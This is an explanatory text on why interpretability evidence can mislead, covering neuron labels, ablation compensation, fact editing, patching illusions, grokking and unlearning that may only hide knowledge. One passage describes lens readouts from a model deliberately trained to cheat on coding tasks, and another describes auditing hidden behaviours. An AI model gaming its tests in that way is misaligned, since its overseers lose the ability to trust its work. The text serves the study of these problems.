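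Some neurons did have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues paired each neuron with common words, sorted sentences into five groups by the neuron's activation, and checked whether each word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection of sentences, 23 to 30% of pairs passed, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four collections. Chance would produce far fewer passes in all four, but an inspector with one collection would find at least 12 times as many apparent meanings as hold in all of them.

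Maps of which tokens an attention head attends to can mislead in a similar way. An inspector who sees a strong link from "Labradoodle" to "dog" may conclude that the head looks up categories. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, and the maps still looked linguistically structured. By the middle layers, the vector at each position contains information from many others, so the link may no longer connect the two words at all. The team described the maps but did not score how linguistic they looked, so it is hard to say how often this happens, but a plausible map on its own is clearly weak evidence. The evidence for the label-copying heads in GPT-J is stronger, because removing them changed the model's answers.

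### When other components compensate

Ablation tests a component's effect on the output, regardless of which sentences activate it most. But later components still run, and they respond to the altered residual stream.

A simple example shows how much this can hide. A model chooses between two names based on the gap between their logits. Head A normally adds 3 to the gap, and the rest of the model adds 1. Head B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 2 when A's signal is missing.

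| Ablated | From A | From B | From the rest | Gap | Probability of the right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| Head A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Head B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |

Ablating head A alone lowers the gap by 1, a third of what A contributes, and ablating head B alone does nothing. An inspector who tested the heads one at a time would call A minor and B irrelevant, although ablating both removes most of the gap.

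In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer in a language model, another often partly compensated. They named this the Hydra effect. Their models had trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for backups to develop. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the effect as a source of false negatives, since a normally dormant backup can step in and make an important component look unimportant.

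In 2024, Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in several families of models. Other components usually restored only part of the ablated head's contribution, though they sometimes overcorrected, and the amount varied a lot between prompts. Part of the repair needs no backup head, because the model rescales its final vector before applying the unembedding. Removing a large contribution shortens the vector, so the rescaling magnifies what is left.

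One remedy is to pass a head's output from the normal run through the unembedding to measure its direct contribution, then compare that with the effect of ablating the head. In the example, a direct contribution of 3 and an ablation effect of 1 would reveal the compensation. This works only for heads that contribute directly to the answer. Another remedy is to ablate components in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, and a behaviour with two backups would require testing triples.

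The same caution applies to whole layers. Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B still performs well when any single layer after the first is removed, but this doesn't show that those layers do nothing.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers also try to find where a model stores individual facts. In causal tracing, a form of activation patching, they run a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" normally, then add noise to the input vectors for the landmark until the model no longer answers "Paris". With the noise still in place, they restore the original activations at one layer and position at a time. If restoring an activation brings back the answer "Paris", the fact seems to be stored there.

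In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit a fact, and the edits worked. Their success does not confirm that the fact was stored there, because in 2023 Hase and colleagues found that the same kind of edit also worked at layers where tracing suggested the fact was not stored. The strength of the tracing result was almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit.

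The arithmetic of the edit shows how this is possible. Let $W$ be the matrix that turns an MLP block's neuron activations into its contribution to the residual stream, and let $k$ be the activations for the Eiffel Tower prompt. To make the block write a chosen vector $v^*$, the simplest edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

Multiplying by $k$ confirms that $W'k = v^*$, and inputs perpendicular to $k$ give the same result as before. The formula works for any $Wk$, including zero. Suppose the final vector stores "Paris" as $(3,0)$ and "Rome" as $(0,3)$. Suppose also that other layers have already supplied $(3,0)$ and this block normally adds nothing for the prompt. If the edit sets $v^* = (-3,3)$, the sum becomes $(0,3)$ and the model answers "Rome" with 95% probability, even though the block never held the fact.

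A changed answer also doesn't mean that the edit has updated the model's knowledge. Makelov and colleagues cite two studies in which editing one fact often failed to change others that follow from it. After the edit above, for example, the model might output that the tower is in Rome but still give its country as France.

Hase's result is consistent with causal tracing being correct. Tracing shows where restoring information is enough to recover the answer, and editing shows where new weights can overwrite it. These can be the same layer, but they don't have to be. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous fact therefore can't rely on tracing to choose the layer, and can't treat a successful edit as proof that the fact was stored there.

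Something similar may hold for broader concepts. *Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026), a blog post on experiments with 28 models, compared two places to disrupt a concept such as negation: the layer where it separates most clearly from its opposite, and a slightly later one where its direction stops rotating. Disruption worked better at the later layer in 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept. In GPT-2-XL, disrupting negation at its clearest layer left 59% of the separation in place, while disrupting it at the later layer left 31%. In Google's Gemma models, however, the later layer was better in only 44% of cases. This is one researcher's work, and the GPT-2-XL figures measure how far apart the activations are, which need not match the effect on the model's answers.

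### Patching along a dormant direction

A concept rarely fills a whole component, so researchers often patch only one direction in its activations. If $v$ is a direction of length one, they change the activation in run B to match run A along $v$ and leave everything else alone:

$$h_B' = h_B + (h_A\cdot v - h_B\cdot v)\,v.$$

Makelov and colleagues showed that this can change the answer even when the component plays no part in the task. Consider a network with three internal numbers, $h = (x, x, 0)$, where $x$ is 1 for "Paris" and −1 for "Rome". Its output is $h_1 + 2h_3$, so it depends on $x$ only through the first number. The second number carries the same information but doesn't affect the output. The third would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

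Now patch from a "Rome" run into a "Paris" run along $v = (0,1,1)/\sqrt2$, which mixes the last two numbers. The projections are $-1/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $-\sqrt2\,v = (0,-1,-1)$:

$$(1,1,0) + (0,-1,-1) = (1,0,-1).$$

The patch changes the output from 1 to $1 - 2 = -1$, as if it had replaced "Paris" with "Rome". But the first number, which the network really uses, hasn't changed. The patch turned a difference in the unread number into activity in the dormant one. Replacing the second and third numbers completely is a larger patch that contains the same direction, yet it gives $(1,-1,0)$ and leaves the output at 1.

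MLP blocks can contain many such combinations. In the smallest GPT-2, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 independent directions in the neurons' activations therefore have no effect on what the block writes, though the activations along them may still vary with the input. The block can also write in directions that carry information between other layers, even if it never does so on the task in question.

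Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where the model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Ben left the shop, and Ben handed a bag to" and must complete it with "Anna". Some attention heads detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to pick the other name. Earlier research had found that one MLP block between these heads contributes almost nothing. The team nevertheless used an automatic search to find a direction in that block that seemed to encode the repeated name's position.

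In the team's early measurements, patching the whole block between prompts with opposite name orders raised the gap in favour of the right name by about 0.4. Patching only the direction lowered it by about 1.3. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the block's output, the effect shrank by a factor of about 3.3, as expected from the three-number example. They also found a direction with a larger effect in a block with random weights attached at the same place. The search therefore depended on little about the block except its position between the heads.

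The method worked when the team searched the residual stream between the two groups of heads. They found a direction that changed the answer through the later heads, as the known mechanism requires. They consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the problem than patches inside MLP blocks.

Wu and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop the search method, replied in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because explanations that most researchers would accept can also meet it. They also attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the search. Makelov and colleagues had noted another interpretation of their result, that the block holds two real signals that normally cancel out and the patch disturbs only one. They thought this unlikely, because almost every MLP block between two communicating components would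 then have to contain such a pair.

Part of the dispute is about the word "illusion". The patch proves that changing a direction can change the answer, but it is not enough to show that the model normally uses that direction for the task, and the result with random weights is a good reason to doubt that it does. Patching the whole block is a useful check, but backup components could also cause a null result there, so it helps to also trace how the effect reaches the output.

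### The 2026 case for readable neurons

Much of the interest in arbitrary directions came from disappointment with neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders.

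In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped find that early evidence, argued that the field had misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a pole. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates, from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4%. In his own 2023 project at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

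The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the figure changes with the cutoff for weak activations. Cammarata acknowledges this and cautions against treating the figure as precise. He also found that an automatic tool had assigned the Titanic neuron unrelated jobs because the tool looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

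Later work measured how neurons affect the output. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its MLP blocks for each token. They zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks, choosing them afresh each time, and the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could judge with 95% accuracy whether it would fire in a passage, although this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. The team accepts that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

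Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give about as compact a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoder features do. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether the model made a verb agree with its subject.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic fellowship project, examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, even if very different texts activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model produce "John" in two unrelated settings: questions about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A list of the texts that most activate this neuron would look like a mixture of computer security and scripture,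 and an automatic description of those texts did not mention John. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

### How much this changes

These results show that the texts that activate an MLP neuron most strongly can make its role look less coherent than it is. An inspector should also examine the neuron's output, which Shone and Dunlap found keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The results also reduce the need to search for arbitrary directions. Searching over 3,072 dimensions gives an inspector much more freedom to assemble a misleading combination than ablating a particular neuron does.

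The 2026 studies do not overturn Bolukbasi's result, because they use "neuron" to mean something different. They examine the hidden units inside MLP blocks, while Bolukbasi examined the numbers in BERT's final vector, which belong to the residual stream, where many components write to every coordinate. The problem with datasets also remains. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire on LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to help anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on the one unusual prompt that matters for safety. Tigges and colleagues themselves describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role for tornadoes. They could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is impressive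 evidence for their descriptions but also shows that even a very large corpus can leave out a neuron's strongest responses.

Even when neurons are readable, a small sample of them is not enough to judge a model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured, in 23 open models, the share of neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold. Because the loss is an average, a neuron that matters only on rare prompts could seem dispensable.

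The sceptics quoted in the MIT Technology Review article go further. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Potts's objection applies more to the essay than to the studies that followed, which include ablations and predictions that others can check. Hilton's is harder to answer, because describing a neuron is only a small part of explaining how millions of them work together. Partial understanding can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and to show that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide knowledge instead of removing it.

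Compensation is just as much of a problem with readable neurons, because a backup can take over from them too. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. An auditor who switches off a readable neuron for a dangerous fact and sees no change has therefore learned very little about whether the model depends on that neuron.

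## Judging a network by one training checkpoint

An inspector who examined every neuron would still see only one set of weights, which further training could change. For example, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do on a clock. They trained it on half of all possible problems and tested it on the other half. The network got nearly every training problem right within 1,000 steps. It made very little progress on the unseen problems until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to match its training accuracy. The team named this delayed improvement grokking.

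Someone who tested the checkpoint at step 50,000 would have found a network that had memorised its training problems and could not divide. That would have described its answers correctly but been a poor guide to what more training would do. More training doesn't always help. On another operation, $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, networks never generalised within the time allowed, even with 95% of the problems to train on. A flat accuracy curve looks the same in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to predict whether a network will generalise.

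### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and then worked out how the finished network adds.

The network treats numbers as positions on a circle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and an angle that passes a full turn wraps round just as the sum does. The embeddings supply the sine and cosine of each angle. If $\theta$ is the angle for $a$ and $\varphi$ the angle for $b$, the attention and MLP layers combine these values through the identity

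$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

and its counterpart for the sine. The output matrices then score every possible answer $c$:

$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Each cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For $k=14$, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because $14\times 8 = 112$ is just short of a full turn of 113. The network therefore uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score about 1.4.

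The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits, and ablations support it. Keeping only the five frequencies in the logits lowered the network's loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions that carry the five waves out of the MLP block raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing at random among 113 answers.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda's team turned these ablations into two measures and applied them to the checkpoints saved during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it is low if the trigonometric method alone can solve the task. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. Removing them makes a network that relies on trigonometry fail, but hardly affects a lookup table of memorised answers, which is spread over many frequencies.

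The measures divide training into three phases, and the table shows one checkpoint from each. An epoch is one pass through the training pairs. Each loss is relative to those in the other two rows.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Conclusion from accuracy | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Conclusion from both measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1,000 (memorisation, up to epoch 1,400) | Low | It has only memorised | High | Low | It has only memorised |
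| Epoch 8,000 (circuit formation, 1,400 to 9,400) | Low | It has only memorised | Lower | Higher | It has partly built a general method and uses it on the training pairs |
| Epoch 12,000 (cleanup, 9,400 to 14,000) | Near 100% | It can add | Lowest | Highest | The general method does the work while memorised answers fade |

Excluded loss is measured by ablation, so its rise shows that the network uses the trigonometric method. Training accuracy can't reveal the switch, because both methods give the right answers on training pairs. On unseen pairs, the memorised part still adds misleading scores. Accuracy on those pairs jumps when weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, removes the memorised part. This happens because the trigonometric method can do the same job with smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or another form of regularisation.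 This depends on the setup, because the million-step run that Power and colleagues report used no weight decay.

A good test score at one checkpoint also doesn't guarantee the same skill later. Barez and colleagues report that Varma and colleagues treated grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. Their theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on too little data.

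### The objection from hindsight

An inspector at epoch 8,000 could not have computed either measure, because the five frequencies came from the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually build progress measures by analysing the completed mechanism and then going back to earlier checkpoints. Nanda's team acknowledges that the measures are specific to one task and cannot predict when accuracy will jump.

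Another of the team's measures needs less hindsight because it tracks how far the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, whichever those are. But it rises sharply only during cleanup, when accuracy is already jumping, so it would have given little warning.

Researchers can measure progress on a different task without knowing its solution. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) gave networks strings of $n$ values, each +1 or −1, and trained them to predict the product of $k$ of those values without revealing which ones. With $n=50$ and $k=3$, there are 19,600 possible triples. Finding two of the three relevant positions doesn't improve accuracy, since the third flips the product half the time. During training, error stays near 50% for a long time and then drops sharply.

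This could look like a random search that eventually gets lucky. But in a million training runs, none finished far ahead of the rest, as a lucky guesser sometimes would. The finishing time also depended mainly on the initial weights, not on the random choice of training examples. And during the plateau the largest change in any weight since the start,

$$\rho_t = \max_i |w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|,$$

revealed gradual progress that did not appear when the labels were noise. An inspector could compute this without knowing the relevant positions, though it shows only that the network is learning something.

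For an idealised network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums, Barak's team proved that the plateau takes up nearly all of training. If $T(\epsilon)$ is the time at which error first falls to $\epsilon$, then for $k\ge 3$

$$\frac{T(0.49)}{T(0)} \ge 1 - O\big((n/k)^{1-k/2}\big).$$

As the number of inputs grows, the ratio approaches 1, so the network spends almost all the time before a perfect score at an error of 49% or worse. But some wide networks with a different activation function had no plateau, and their error fell steadily from the start.

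### Image generators that need a stronger prompt

The hidden progress in arithmetic and parity is an unfinished mechanism, whereas an image-generating network may be able to produce the right output before ordinary prompts bring it out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen, and graded the results with a classifier.

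With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps and others never did. Two other methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000. One added or subtracted the internal component for a concept such as "blue". The other exaggerated the prompt, for example by changing the requested colour from RGB (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). A checkpoint from step 7,000 would therefore have failed a test with ordinary prompts but passed with either of the other methods.

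Neither method worked before about step 6,000, which suggests that the intervention itself wasn't drawing the blue circle. If it were, it should have worked on earlier checkpoints too. Park's team found that the ability appeared suddenly even inside the model. This differs from grokking, and it means that someone who inspected step 5,000 would have had no gradual internal trend to extrapolate.

The team repeated the test on photographs of celebrities, leaving out women with hats. Ordinary prompts did not reliably produce an image of a woman with a hat at any point in 2 million steps, but internal interventions began to work around step 500,000. The main evidence still comes from simple shapes, and Park and colleagues caution that real concepts are often hierarchical or relational.

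### Forecasting a skill in language models

A measure designed with hindsight on one network can still be a fair test on the next. The best example in language models involves induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If a text has mentioned "Anna Karenina" and "Anna" comes up again, the model predicts "Karenina". This requires an attention head that attends to the previous token, so that a later head can find the earlier "Anna" and copy what followed.

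*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) fixed three predictions about this order before testing them on two open model families, OLMo-1 and OLMo-2, and all three held in both. After 1 billion training tokens, OLMo-2 had the previous-token head but could not yet copy, and by 21 billion it could. In OLMo-1, the head was present at 8 billion tokens and copying passed the threshold by 12 billion. The OLMo-2 checkpoints are so far apart that the head may have preceded copying by much less than 20 billion tokens.

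Predicting when induction will start is harder. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) fixed the constants of its formula before measuring held-out models, and forecast the start with an error of 8.7%. The same calculation with 200 randomly chosen heads was off by 42.5%, no better than guessing. A version that needed less computation used one attention score from step 512, 0.36% of the way through training, and had a median error of 12.8% across six models. But the ability to learn from context in real text appeared at the same time as the complete mechanism. Only an ingredient of the mechanism appeared earlier, so an inspector who waited for the complete mechanism would have had no warning.

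These forecasts rely on measurements from the run in question. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten random initialisations at each of five Pythia sizes and found that some skills appear abruptly, at times that vary between initialisations. A timetable from one run may therefore be wrong for another that differs only in its initialisation. A skill can also weaken after it appears. In Pythia 70M, the induction score later fell from 0.93 to 0.36.

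### Grokking in pretraining

Language models see most of their training text only once, so there is no simple split between memorised and unseen problems. A smooth average loss can also hide sudden improvements on some groups of examples. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found such improvements by breaking the overall loss down into groups of similar examples.

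Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They found no single jump across all tasks, but when they matched groups of training texts with related test questions, test accuracy in each pair rose after the loss on the texts had levelled off. In between, the model kept changing which of its blocks (the "experts") it used, and different texts came to use more of the same ones.

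Part of that result follows from how the team grouped the test questions. They sorted them by the checkpoint from which the model's answers stayed correct, so accuracy in each group had to rise around that point. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise two further objections in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. Li's team fine-tuned every checkpoint before testing it, so it is unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern. They also judged memorisation by training loss, without a validation set.

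Muckatira's team trained its own models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, and tested whether they preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. It divided the test pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text, and measured how much later the models reached 80% accuracy on the unseen group. Six kinds of grammar had a measurable transition, and the delay was significant in five of them when compared with 1,000 random splits. The sixth, a test of agreement between determiners and nouns, showed no delay. Phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, and the random splits don't correct for that, so memorising the exact phrase may not fully explain the delay.

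Task difficulty also seems to affect whether a network's internals show any warning of a new ability. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight tasks such as sorting and multiplication. Probes recovered the right answer before the networks could produce it. Billa also measured how many dimensions a task's activations effectively occupy. This number fell and then recovered before the networks learned any of the hard tasks, but it gave no warning of the easy ones. The finding on hard tasks is weaker than it sounds, because the fall came within the first 1,000 steps on every task and the hard tasks generally took thousands of steps to learn, so any change that early would have come first.

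In Pythia 2.8B, Billa reports a gap of about 49,000 training steps between the internal change and success at logical deduction, but no gap on easy benchmarks. The deduction test had only 26 prompts, and the model's accuracy on it was 50% at the end of training.

### Readings that do not move with the skill

Comparing checkpoints helps little if the chosen measurement barely changes between them. *Lagged Coupling* scores its probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In all six Pythia sizes, the probes already scored at least 0.99 at step 1,000 of 143,000. The largest model's own answer scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over the same training. An inspector who had only the probe would have judged the model competent almost at the start. The study has no untrained checkpoint, so it is unclear how much of that 0.99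 came from the first 1,000 steps.

Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had little effect on the answers in the smaller models as well as the largest, with no clear difference in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. The study also preregistered two predictions about how the timing would change with model size and over training, and the results for both were indeterminate.

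The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model answers can widen during training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) examined questions with six candidate answers that Pythia 1.4B got wrong. Over pretraining, the number of cases where a probe picked the right candidate but the model gave it less than a one-in-six probability rose from 64 to 147, even though the model's total errors fell. The probes used a different layer at each checkpoint and the records don't identify individual questions, so it's unclear whether the same questions changed category.

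Reinforcement learning can produce the reverse, a skill that improves while the reading stays flat. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed 13 checkpoints of a model trained on problems with automatically checkable answers. The model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but a probe for one type of arithmetic error, a number off by 3, scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, with no detectable trend. The gain was small and the probe covered only one type of error, but someone who relied on that probe would have concluded training had changed nothing.

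### Before and after post-training

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to its base model. In one prompt, the user reports taking either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and says the pain is gone. At the word "is", before any request, the post-trained model's readout contained "safe" for the 1,000 mg dose and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the 8,000 mg dose. The base model's readout was about pain and feelings for both doses.

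The same thing happened in nine prompts that mentioned a death in passing. While the models were still reading the user's message, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked high in the post-trained model's lens readout but much lower in the base model's. This difference is unlikely to be an artefact of the lens working badly on the base model, because the words reached the top of the base model's readout once it was writing its reply, which was just as sympathetic. Post-training seems to have changed when the reaction appears more than whether the model can produce it.

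Other readouts suggest that the post-trained model keeps track of its own behaviour. When the researchers made it begin an answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, "BUT" appeared in the readout far more strongly than in the base model. In 88% of cases, the post-trained model still went on to argue for the option. The researchers also told both models not to think about a subject while copying a sentence. In the post-trained model's readout, a word beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model's. The researchers only tentatively interpret this as self-monitoring, because the words might be a response to the instruction itself rather than to a failure to follow it.

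A verdict on a base model may not hold for the assistant built from it. Intermediate stages can differ too. Gurnee's team examined four checkpoints of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were absent from the normal baseline's readout. They appeared after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. At that stage, the words could have been an early sign of the later behaviour or just a trace of the documents' subject matter. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal, and safety training only partly reduced it.

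### Reusing a lens on a later checkpoint

Inspectors often have a tool fitted to an earlier version of a model. Belrose and colleagues tested whether a tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B would work on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. They combined the corrections learned on LLaMA with Vicuna's own unembedding. On general text, the reused lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna. On conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

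A J-lens transferred less well in the experiments on models that give in to a majority. The public lens for Gemma-4-E4B came from the base model, so Ni and Zou refitted it on the instruction-tuned version they studied. The refitted lens gave a reading of 0.24 for the unstated middle step, while the base model's lens gave 0.11 on the same test, and the uncertainty ranges do not overlap. Refitting alone seems to matter little. For Llama it changed the reading only from 0.03 to 0.02, and for Qwen3.5-4B a different choice of fitting text moved readings by about 0.02 or less. Most of the gap in Gemma therefore probably comes from fitting the lens on the wrong version of the model.

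The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Belrose's team measured how closely the lens matched the model's output on average, and that match can stay close even when one weakly represented word drops out of the top 100. Even the outdated lens detected the middle step in Gemma, so it got the direction of the effect right but not its size. An inspector who finds nothing with an inherited lens should refit it before reporting an absence. Ni and Zou did this with only 100 text sequences.

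The checkpoint files also need checking. *Lagged Coupling* compared digital fingerprints of every Pythia file before using it and found that a public series of checkpoints for the 2.8B model was corrupted.

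## Unlearned models that still hold the knowledge

Developers sometimes need to remove knowledge from a model, such as private details about a person or instructions for building a weapon. Retraining a large model from scratch without that text usually costs too much, so they train the existing model a little further until it stops giving the unwanted answers. Researchers call this unlearning. Ideally, the result would be indistinguishable from a model that had never seen the text. This is hard for inspectors to check because unlearning changes the activations they read with lenses and probes.

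### How unlearning works

An unlearning method uses a forget set of text the model should lose and a retain set of text it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, making the right answers less and less likely. Because nothing limits this process, the model soon collapses. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) compares eight methods that avoid this collapse in different ways.

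Gradient difference lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. NPO (negative preference optimization) treats the forget-set answers as replies that a user has rejected. If $r$ is the probability of such an answer divided by its probability in the original model, NPO minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty. This levels off at zero as $r$ shrinks, whereas gradient ascent minimises $\log r$, which can fall for ever. "I don't know" training replaces the right answers with refusals and trains the model on those. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the activations instead. At one chosen layer, it pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and holds those for retain-set text in place.

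The first three methods score only the model's outputs, so their training can succeed as soon as the answer stops appearing, whether the knowledge is gone or a late layer blocks the answer. RMU shifts the model's internal activations, but the shifted activations may still carry their original information.

### A clean output and a clean lens

*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, February 2026) reported successful unlearning across languages, in both the model's outputs and its internals. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on high-school chemistry questions in seven languages, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then applied RMU at layer 9 of 32, using only English, Spanish and Portuguese text. Accuracy on the chemistry questions fell from 86% to 2% in English and from 68% to 1% in German, which the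 unlearning had not used. Average accuracy on history and law fell only from 59% to 55%.

Accuracy alone can't distinguish removal from suppression, so Li and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure the probability of the right answer at intermediate layers. It had collapsed there too. When they ran RMU at layer 30 instead, neither the accuracy nor this probability changed. They concluded that unlearning at layer 9 had removed the knowledge rather than just suppressing the output.

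Their results also include the original model, before it had trained on any of these questions, and that comparison raises a doubt.

| Llama-3.1-8B on English chemistry | Accuracy | Logit lens probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12% | 23.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 86% | 29.4% |
| After unlearning at layer 9 | 2% | 1.5% |

If unlearning had only undone the fine-tuning, the lens reading should have returned to about 23%. The questions have four options, so a model that knew no chemistry but expected one of the four letters would still give the right one about 25%. Lack of knowledge alone should therefore not lower the reading to 1.5%. A more likely cause is RMU itself, which moves the activations away from the format that the logit lens can decode.

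RMU displaces the activations only for text like the forget set, so the lens's reading for English history and law, which stayed at 32%, doesn't show that the lens can read the chemistry activations. A lens reading on chemistry therefore can't confirm that the chemistry knowledge is gone, though none of this proves that it is still there.

### A direction the output ignores

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why a clean output is weak evidence that a model has forgotten something. The two-token network illustrates this. Suppose its final vector holds the logits for "Paris" and "Rome", in that order, and is $(8,5)$ when some secret is true and $(3,0)$ when it is false. "Paris" leads by 3 in both cases, so the network outputs "Paris" with 95% probability whether or not the secret is true. A probe that adds the two logits gets 13 if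 the secret is true and 3 if it is false, so it can distinguish the two cases perfectly.

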